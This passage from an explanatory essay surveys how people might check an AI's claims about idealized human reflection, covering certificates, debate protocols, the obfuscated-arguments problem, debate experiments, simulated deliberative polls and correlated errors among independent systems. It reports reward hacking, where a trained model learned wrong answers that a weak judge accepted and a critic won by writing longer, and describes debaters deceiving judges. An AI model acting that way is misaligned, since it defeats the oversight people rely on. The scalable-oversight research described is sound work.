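| Known rules or equations | Axioms and rules of inference | Laws of motion and heat, with approximations for clouds and other fine detail | None for how argument changes opinions over centuries |
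| Later observations | Not needed | Decades of temperatures | None for the final answer, some for short forecasts |
| Track record | Long for proof assistants, short for AI-written proofs | 14 of 17 projections consistent after correction for forcing | None for the task itself |

A proof checker could be more useful for Christiano's version than for CEV, because his U is defined mathematically, so a statement about it might in principle have a proof that a kernel could check. Nobody can write such a proof yet, because there is no usable brain model. However, researchers working on interactive proofs and debate study whether a weak checker could confirm a result like this without redoing the computation.

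The missing equations seem to be the most serious gap. Climate scientists also have to project beyond what they have measured, for example to carbon dioxide levels that no instrument has recorded. They can do this with some confidence because laboratories have independently tested much of the underlying physics. But nobody can derive from the physics of neurons how a person's view of justice will change after a hundred years of argument. An AI might learn patterns from how people have changed their minds, but no law comparable to conservation of energy guarantees that those patterns will hold for minds that know more and think faster.

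Unlike a climate forecast for 2100, a prediction of what extrapolated humanity would want can never be checked against later observations. But people can score the AI's predictions of short deliberations that do take place. If they record the wrong predictions along with the right ones, they can measure how quickly its accuracy falls as the deliberations get longer. A steep fall between a day and a month would be a good reason to reject the narrow ranges it gives for the outcome of a thousand years of deliberation. Steady accuracy would be encouraging, but it would leave open whether something changes after the first decade, a period that no study of this kind has covered.

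## Asking for a proof that is cheaper to check than to produce

A track record shows how often an AI has been right about other questions. People could also ask for extra information that lets them confirm a particular answer with much less work than it took to find. Computer scientists call this information a certificate.

Solving a Sudoku may take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check the solution in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do, and it also lists tasks that are not. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

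The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether a Sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check. But the definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes", so there may be no short way to show that a large grid has no solution.

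### When checking is harder than producing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has warned against concluding from NP problems that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it stops.

Critics replied that this is the wrong comparison for delegated work, because an employer who asks for a program that stops can send back one she doesn't understand and ask for a plainer one. Wentworth answered that the programmer may be trying to fool her with a program that only looks as if it stops. His critics then said that she can get help, since a security hole in a large program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody else has pointed it out. Wentworth was not convinced, because juries often seem unable to recognize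 a real flaw in a lawyer's case even after the other lawyer has explained it.

Sending work back is less useful with idealized reflection. The employer can reject a program she doesn't understand because many other programs stop, and she needs only one that she understands. A definition of reflection has at most one answer, so if that answer has no short proof, people can't ask for another correct answer that does. They could decide to act only on answers that come with a certificate, which would be cautious but would probably exclude many of the conclusions they needed an AI to find.

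### Three things an AI might certify

Suppose the AI reports that 80% of extrapolated humanity would leave most reachable galaxies unsettled for a thousand years. It might offer a certificate for any of these statements:

- *Faithful execution.* The AI ran a stated program, and the program's output was 80%.
- *Match with the definition.* The program's output is what the written definition picks out, within a stated error.
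- *Settled conclusion.* People who reflected well would come to favour waiting, and no further argument would change their minds.

Computer scientists can already certify that a computation was executed faithfully, using methods from a field called verifiable computation. One of its main tools is the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier accepts true statements and very probably rejects false ones. In principle, this lets it check a computation that would take exponentially long to repeat. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that compact proofs known as SNARGs or SNARKs are already widely used in practice.

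Such a proof could show that an AI ran its program correctly and did not change the result, which would settle much of the reporting claim. It would not show that the program computes the outcome of idealized reflection, because a program that averaged made-up opinions could pass the same check.

The standard methods also need the whole program in explicit mathematical form. They fail if the program sometimes needs a person's judgement, because the verifier cannot see how the person reaches it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol with a single prover can verify all computations of this kind. If the output depends on a million human answers all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

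Chen and colleagues find protocols for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If the output can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier needs to spot-check on the order of a hundred of them. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Certifying that an answer matches the definition is much harder. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on Wentworth's doubts about delegation, imagines an AI giving someone a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best for her by her own long-term values. Even if the logic is valid, she doesn't understand her values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from correct assumptions about them. Another commenter replies that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem, because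 nobody can describe a process that would solve it even with unlimited computing power.

Christiano's U avoids the second difficulty, since its definition is such a process. But the fridge buyer's difficulty would remain, because someone would still have to decide whether the brain in the definition modeled the person well.

### Why one good argument cannot show that a conclusion is settled

The AI might argue that people should wait because settling the galaxies is irreversible and they should learn more first. A reader who finds this convincing has learned that there is at least one good argument for waiting, much as a filled-in Sudoku shows that the puzzle has at least one solution. That doesn't prove the claim that people would still favour waiting after hearing every relevant objection, including any the AI left out.

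One objection is that the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year. The AI could reply that a thousand-year delay would lose only a tiny share of them. Someone might then object that even a tiny share contains a vast number of possible lives, and the AI would need another reply. The claim that a conclusion is settled is therefore nested: for every objection there is a reply such that, for every objection to that reply, there is another reply, and so on.

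A chess player who claims to have a forced win is in a similar position. A complete proof has to cover every move the opponent could make, not just one winning line, so it quickly becomes too long to read. With ten serious objections at each stage, it would have a million branches after six exchanges.

An opponent can make this manageable. If a second AI argues against the conclusion and is good at finding weaknesses, it will choose the most damaging objection at each stage, and the judge has to follow only that line of argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the general result that a judge can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE if two debaters alternate and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE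 contains all of NP and is probably much larger.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

The method is easiest to see in a dispute about plain calculation. Two AIs, A and B, have each run the same program for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and they report different results. A judge who can carry out only a few steps can still find out which result is wrong:

1. The judge asks both AIs for the full state of the computation at the halfway point, meaning everything in its memory at that moment.
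2. If the two states differ, the AIs diverged in the first half. If the states match, they diverged in the second half.
3. The judge repeats the question for the half in which they diverged. Every round halves the stretch in dispute, so after 40 rounds only one step is left.
4. A and B now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The judge carries out the step and sees which of them is wrong.

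Computer scientists call this refereed delegation when the two provers are servers that a customer does not trust. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a close variant in which A states the middle configuration and B chooses which half to challenge. In another variant, A writes out the entire computation, B points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place.

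The procedure works if at least one of the two AIs is honest and can run the whole program. If both make the same mistake, they report the same result and the judge doesn't detect it.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for questions that require human judgement. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The AIs learn by playing against each other. If both play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE, but can answer only questions in NP by judging answers directly.

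In an early test, debaters competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's answers to the small questions at the end are correct. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the method also depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this assumption, and Chen and colleagues regard it as one of the main weaknesses of debate.

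### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described a case where the assumption fails, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and A claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that A's claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors. A then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To refute this, B has to pick a range that contains one, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time. B therefore knows that the argument has a flaw but cannot show the judge where it is.

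B would probably be in a worse position in a debate about morals, where it would have no quick way to test whether the conclusion was false. A might argue, in a hundred plausible steps, that people would eventually welcome their own extinction. If B could not identify the bad step, the judge might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that there wasn't one.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by requiring the debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a human could check. An honest debater can then win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human answers are fixed and predictable, the number of steps the judge has to consult people about doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

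People often disagree, so the protocol also has a version that uses probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as clearly flawed and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree. If the other AI challenges this step, human raters look at the study. The first AI wins if the share who agree that the study is flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

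The theorem makes strong assumptions about human judgement. A person with enough time must be able to check the entire argument, and the debaters must be able to predict people's judgements very accurately. In the version with probabilities, the result also must not be too sensitive to small errors. If changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by at most Kδ, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument with a million steps, that means well below 1,000.

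### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step of a long argument would take a great deal of work. In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a human can judge the last one.

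The second AI, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. If one of a hundred parts is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 1% chance of being false. The prover cannot reliably find a part where this estimate is badly wrong, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

This creates a risk that the estimator will defeat sound arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest prover will win only if the prover can find a stable argument. The number ρ measures how unstable an argument is. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did, ρ is 4. An argument with twenty premises that all have to be true has a ρ of 20. If a true claim has only unstable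 arguments, the protocol rejects it.

The honest estimator's guarantee does not need stability, but it holds only on average across many questions. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability requirement but gives a guarantee for each individual question. In its protocol, the first AI also states which parts of its argument are true. The second AI can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or it can choose a part to dispute. Suppose the first AI claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its view, but at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supportive do not support it. Ten independent random picks from the list would include at least one of these about 94% of the time. If it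 had claimed only 50 of 99 papers, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and the second AI would have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to the answers but not to how they were reached. All earlier theoretical work on debate treats it this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal results of this kind also let human judgements define what is correct, so they do not show how to correct a judge who is wrong.

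### What the experiments have found

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review early experiments on debate, whose results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Debate outperformed consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A 2024 study found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer the question directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly notes that most positive findings come from experiments in which judges had no access to reference materials.

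Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

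The improvement from debate is substantial, but the judges chose between only two statements, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied programming problems and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic had no measurable effect.

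The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and when the judge checked its objections rather than accepting or summarizing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the finding suggests a problem for predictions about idealized reflection, because without known answers nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge.

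Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train an AI on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because the judge favoured long ones and the critic otherwise learned to win almost every debate by writing more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that human judges can also be swayed by presentation.

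All of these researchers knew the correct answers to their questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead used subjective questions to which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer, so it could not measure the judge's accuracy. A debate about what humanity would conclude on reflection would have the same limitation.

### When the last step is someone's next thought

Suppose a definition lets a simulated woman reflect for 200 years, and two AIs disagree on what she concludes about the galaxies. If the judge halves the disputed period 33 times, less than a second remains. The AIs agree on her state of mind at the start of that interval but disagree about what she thinks next.

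If the definition includes an exact mathematical model of her brain, the judge can apply the model's rules to this last step and see which AI is right. This would be a real certificate for the model's output, and the judge would not need to understand the woman, but people would have to trust the model.

If the definition refers only to what she would think, the judge needs another way to find out. Early in the process, the judge could ask the real woman. By year 150, her simulated self has learned things that no living person knows, so asking the real woman would test the wrong mind. The debate theorems let the judge put the last question to actual people, but here the people whose judgement matters are idealized, so nobody can ask them.

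Halving also requires both AIs to run exactly the same program. Two honest AIs with slightly different models of the woman would disagree within the first second, and the procedure would lead the judge to some trivial difference that may not affect the woman's conclusion.

The AIs could argue about larger steps instead, such as whether a certain argument would change her mind in year 50. They would then have to state probabilities, and the limits on sensitivity would apply. If reading one novel early could turn her into an egoist, a small error about one step could change the outcome, and debate might save little or no work. This sensitivity is close to what Yudkowsky meant by spread. Debate is more promising for conclusions she would reach by many routes, because a mistake about one route would matter less.

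A simpler option is to have the AIs debate whether any objection defeats the conclusion, with someone alive today as the judge. If the conclusion survives, the judge has learned that this opponent could not find an objection the judge found convincing. That is useful evidence, but it falls far short of showing that no objection would ever succeed. If the conclusion fails, people have a specific objection to examine, although a wiser judge might have rejected that objection.

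Even a very accurate model of the woman may not be good enough if her conclusion depends on many responses. A model that predicts each response correctly 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right, assuming the errors are independent. The judge therefore needs to know the model's error rate, and can measure it only by comparing the model's predictions with real people's responses.

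## Testing the method on deliberations that people have actually held

The CEV paper contains a rule for deciding when to trust a model of this kind. Yudkowsky would trust nothing, whether a procedure, a piece of information or a moral principle, "until you see that it works better than you do". Before anyone believes an AI about the outcome of idealized reflection, then, it should at least predict real changes of mind better than the people who are checking it. A fair test could go like this:

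1. Organizers pick a deliberation that has not happened yet. They publish the questions, the briefing material and the scoring rule.
2. The AI receives the participants' starting answers and predicts how the group's average on each question will change, with a range and a probability. Human forecasters do the same.
3. The organizers keep all predictions sealed until the participants have finished and answered the questions again.
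4. They score the AI, the human forecasters, and an imaginary forecaster who always predicts no change.

The test includes human forecasters because Yudkowsky's rule requires an AI to do better than people. It includes the imaginary forecaster because opinions on some questions hardly change, so an AI could look accurate without understanding anything about persuasion. The test must use a future deliberation because an AI may have read the results of past ones.

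Organizers can score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score penalizes overconfidence. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

### What to predict

Deliberative polls are the most convenient source of test cases. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey the sample, let it study and discuss the issue, and survey it again. Participants learn facts, and the group's average opinion often shifts substantially. The polls put two clauses of CEV, "knew more" and "had grown up farther together",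 into practice on a small scale, though only for a few days.

Researchers could also interview people before and after a longer period of study, such as a degree in philosophy. These people have time to change more deeply, and they can explain what changed their minds. But people who choose to study philosophy are unusual, and they also get several years older during the degree, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reflection.

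History offers the longest periods of deliberation to test against. For example, researchers could test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1800 can predict what later generations thought of slavery. ProgressGym, a 2024 project by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, takes a similar approach with language models for nine centuries. However, the researchers made these models by further training a modern model on old texts, so they may still contain information about later events. Training a model from scratch on old texts would avoid this problem but leave much less training data.

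Even with a cleaner model, history would be an imperfect test of whether an AI can predict the results of reflection. Moral views changed partly because of wars and new technology, and partly because older people died and younger ones with other views took their place. An AI could predict all these changes correctly and still be wrong about what the people of 1800 would have concluded if they had thought longer.

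### Predicting what people already think

An AI that misjudges people's present opinions is unlikely to get their future ones right. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, and they also filled in surveys. A language model then used this material to predict each person's answers to 150 other questions from the General Social Survey, a major US opinion survey.

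| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible benchmark because a simulation can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Predictions based on someone's age, race and party were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while predictions based on the interview were much more accurate.

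An earlier version of this project reported a higher figure, 85% accuracy relative to people's agreement with themselves. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale in the current version.

The extra material did not help with economic games played for real money. The simulated people behaved more rationally than the real ones, meaning they chose options that would earn them more. This bias complicates tests of a model of idealized reflection, because an AI that makes people too rational by mistake can appear to be idealizing them on purpose.

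*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is more discouraging. A digital twin is a language model's imitation of a particular person. The people imitated here had already answered more than 500 questions each. Across 19 pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information.

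The gap between the two projects probably has several causes. One is that predicting an answer nearly everyone gives doesn't raise the correlation. Another is that many of the twins' questions were less like those in an ordinary opinion survey. The second cause is more worrying for someone checking an AI, because a question about idealized reflection is about as far from an ordinary opinion survey as a question can get.

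Accuracy also varies between populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that three AI systems got the direction of differences between groups right 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated Koreans matched the direction of only 49 of 110 group differences in national surveys and reversed 51.

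### Predicting how people change their minds

In 2019, the deliberative poll America in One Room brought together 526 registered US voters to discuss immigration, health care and other issues. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five AI models the participants' demographic profiles and the same briefing material, then compared changes in the models' answers to 72 questions with changes in the participants' answers. Five of these questions measured what participants thought of the other party's supporters.

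Among the real participants, hostility on these five questions fell by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among GPT-5.1's simulated participants, it rose by 0.50. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, it fell five to seven times as much as among the real participants, and with DeepSeek V3 it barely changed. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.21, smaller than that of any of the five models, though DeepSeek V3's error was only slightly larger.

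Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. So even when a model's answers shift in the same direction as real people's, the arguments may not be causing the shift.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real participants also talked in small groups and heard competing experts, while the models in the main test only read the briefing. The study covers one American poll, and all five models came out before 2026.

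Jang and colleagues used newer models and a 2017 South Korean poll in which a citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and put them in groups of six for three rounds of discussion. They repeated this with six models.

Among real panelists who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction, 59.3% did after studying the issue, and 59.2% did after a three-day session. The simulated citizens' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, but with all six models a majority ended up wanting to halt construction. Their final support for resuming was 10 to 29 points below the real panel's. Predicting no change from the panel's first survey would have missed by about two points.

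Again, the real deliberation was much richer than the simulated one. Each simulated citizen was also based on only five facts, such as age and occupation, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. When they gave the models each real person's first answer, the final shares came closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated citizens stuck to the side they had been given.

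Another of their experiments matters for CEV because it produced misleading convergence. On six of seven policy questions, simulated discussions ended in roughly the same place whether everyone started on one side, everyone started on the other, or the group was evenly split. This convergence seems to come largely from the models' own leanings rather than from reflection leading people to a single answer, because in five of the six models, simulated citizens who never saw each other's arguments ended up in nearly the same place as those who did. An AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes could report strong agreement for the same reason.

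Both studies tested the same method, in which a model plays each participant. An AI might do better by forecasting the group's average directly. When asked directly, all six models in the Korean study answered correctly that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, but their simulated citizens still opposed it overall. So a fair test of direct forecasting would need a future deliberation, and neither study included one. Neither study compared the models with human forecasters, so Yudkowsky's condition remains untested.

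These results are still a useful warning. Yudkowsky wanted an attempt at CEV to fail early and visibly if the AI could not predict human moral judgements. If simulations predict people's views after a few days of deliberation less accurately than assuming no change, they give people no reason to rely on the same method for centuries of deliberation.

### Bargains that nobody has struck

Some researchers have asked AI models to simulate idealized people instead of real ones. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI should approximate what everyone affected by a decision would agree to if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. One way to define the best agreement is as the one with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured against having no agreement. By this definition, an agreement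 in which two people each gain 4 (a product of 16) is better than one in which they gain 9 and 1 (a product of 9), although the second has a larger total gain.

Levine and colleagues tested models on 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one case, an AI has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. Following the usual rule gives the right answer in the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone benefits if the AI breaks the rule, and the owner would presumably consent. When instructed to simulate a negotiation, the models were almost always right on both sets.

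However, the researchers used their own theory to decide which answers were right. The high score shows that models can apply that theory to short, clear cases, but it does not show what real people would agree to after bargaining. Researchers could test this by having the affected parties negotiate some of the cases, though those parties would lack the full information and unlimited time of the idealized bargainers.

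### What 100 correct predictions would show

Suppose a future AI did much better and got all 100 of its predictions right. If its true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. People could therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n after n correct predictions in a row, so showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 of them. A single error in 100 predictions would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

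This calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. Predictions about the same poll usually are not, since one mistaken idea about the participants can make many of them wrong. If 100 correct predictions came from ten polls, and the AI tended to get a whole poll right or wrong, the evidence would be closer to ten successes than to 100. Ten successes only show that the error rate is below about 26%.

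People also need to decide beforehand what counts as correct, because an AI that gives very wide ranges can be right every time and tell them almost nothing. 100 predictions are too few to check a claim of 99% confidence like the one in the galaxies report, because an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 3% of the time will often make a similar number of errors.

The most important problem is again generality. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and nobody can draw a random sample of the conclusions people would reach after a thousand years of reflection.

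### From three days to a thousand years

Nearly all of these tests are at what Yudkowsky calls short distance. If a panelist changes her mind about nuclear power after three days, she can explain why, and her earlier self would probably understand. People most need an AI for claims at long distance, but no real person has reached such a conclusion, so there is nothing to score the AI against.

Predicting the outcome of a short deliberation may also take different skills from predicting the outcome of a long one. Most of a person's beliefs stay the same over three days, so an AI can do well by knowing what she already thinks. Over centuries, almost everything would depend on predicting how her beliefs change, and the simulations did worst at predicting changes.

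One reply is to test in growing steps, from a day of deliberation up to several years, and see how fast the errors grow. This might extend the tested range, but the first few steps would not determine the rest of the curve. Suppose an AI's average error is 2 percentage points after a day and 4 after a month. The error after a thousand years will be about 9.5 points if every thirtyfold increase in time adds 2 points, but about 27 if every such increase doubles the error. Both patterns fit the first two measurements exactly, and researchers would have to wait about two and a half years for the result of a test at the next thirtyfold step.

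The AI scored in a ten-year test would probably be obsolete by the end, because developers replace their models within months. Organizers could keep the old model running, but they would have to show that its successor makes the same kinds of mistakes.

Another reply is to test the parts of the process whose results can be checked independently. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that CEV presupposes factual accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". People can already check an AI for both, for example by scoring its forecasts of events. Kazeev and Phan use this to argue for training AI directly on such standards, not to verify CEV, but the same checks would help with verification. An AI that is often wrong about astronomy should not be trusted to predict what people would think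 about distant galaxies if they knew the facts.

Other parts have no outside answer, so no forecasting score can show whether an AI has correctly worked out who people wish they were or which influences they would want to count. Yudkowsky also warns that subsystems people trust individually may not deserve trust when they work together. In the Korean experiments, for example, AI judges rated the simulated debates for respect, the quality of the reasons, and how well speakers responded to one another. Discussions in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as those in which almost half the participants did. The models' ability to produce good arguments and polite replies was very little evidence of whether they could predict how such arguments affect people.

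## Comparing answers from independently built systems

Organizers can score an AI against real deliberations only for as long as real people have deliberated. For longer deliberations, they can put the same question to several AIs and compare the answers. Suppose five teams each build a system from the same written definition, and all five report that extrapolated humanity would leave most reachable galaxies unsettled for a thousand years. If the systems have little in common, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

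The comparison mainly tests the computation claim. Five systems can all correctly work out where a bad definition leads.

### How much five matching answers are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Voters err independently if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is.

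If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, it says "yes" with probability 0.8 when the truth is yes and 0.2 when it is no. One "yes" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four. Five independent "yes" answers from such systems multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the systems share one source of error and answer as one. The chance that all five answer "yes" is then:

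- 0.7 × 0.8^5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.469, if the truth is yes
- 0.7 × 0.2^5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.060, if the truth is no

Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of only about 7.8. Most of the loss comes from the second line. Five independent systems would all be wrong about three times in 10,000, so even a small chance of a common cause matters far more than the chance that all five err independently.

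| Chance of a shared source of error | Factor for five "yes" answers | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 143 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 18 | 94.9% |
| 30% | 7.8 | 88.6% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% |

Adding more systems would not necessarily help. With ten unanimous systems and the same 30% chance, the factor drops to about 5.3. Ten independent systems of this quality would all answer correctly only about one time in nine, so complete agreement is evidence that they are not independent.

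Another calculation uses the average correlation r between the systems' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Under a formula from survey statistics, n systems count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview ten members of one household instead of ten strangers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the result cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand systems would count as fewer than two.

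### Why separate teams are not enough

Forbidding the teams to communicate prevents only some shared errors. Systems that learned from the same data have the same gaps, and systems that use the same method share its biases. For example, in the Korean nuclear study, simulated citizens from all six models ended up opposing construction, while the real panel supported it. The teams also need to interpret the definition separately, because any misreading in a single official explanation would spread to all of them.

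Even this leaves errors that nobody passed on. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

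Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the specification called for rounding, so the two comparisons gave different answers in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently can make mistakes in the same parts.

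Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. Working from the same specification, 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of these passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language or the company behind the tool did not remove the overlap.

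Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 of the million tests, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131. Part of this improvement was easy to get, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and two better ones could outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

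### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate modelling centres are separate organizations, but they have borrowed code and ideas from one another for decades. *Climate model genealogy* (Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman, 2013) grouped models by how similar their simulated climates were. The groups often matched the models' development history. Most models closely resembled their predecessors, and some resembled models from other centres with which they shared code.

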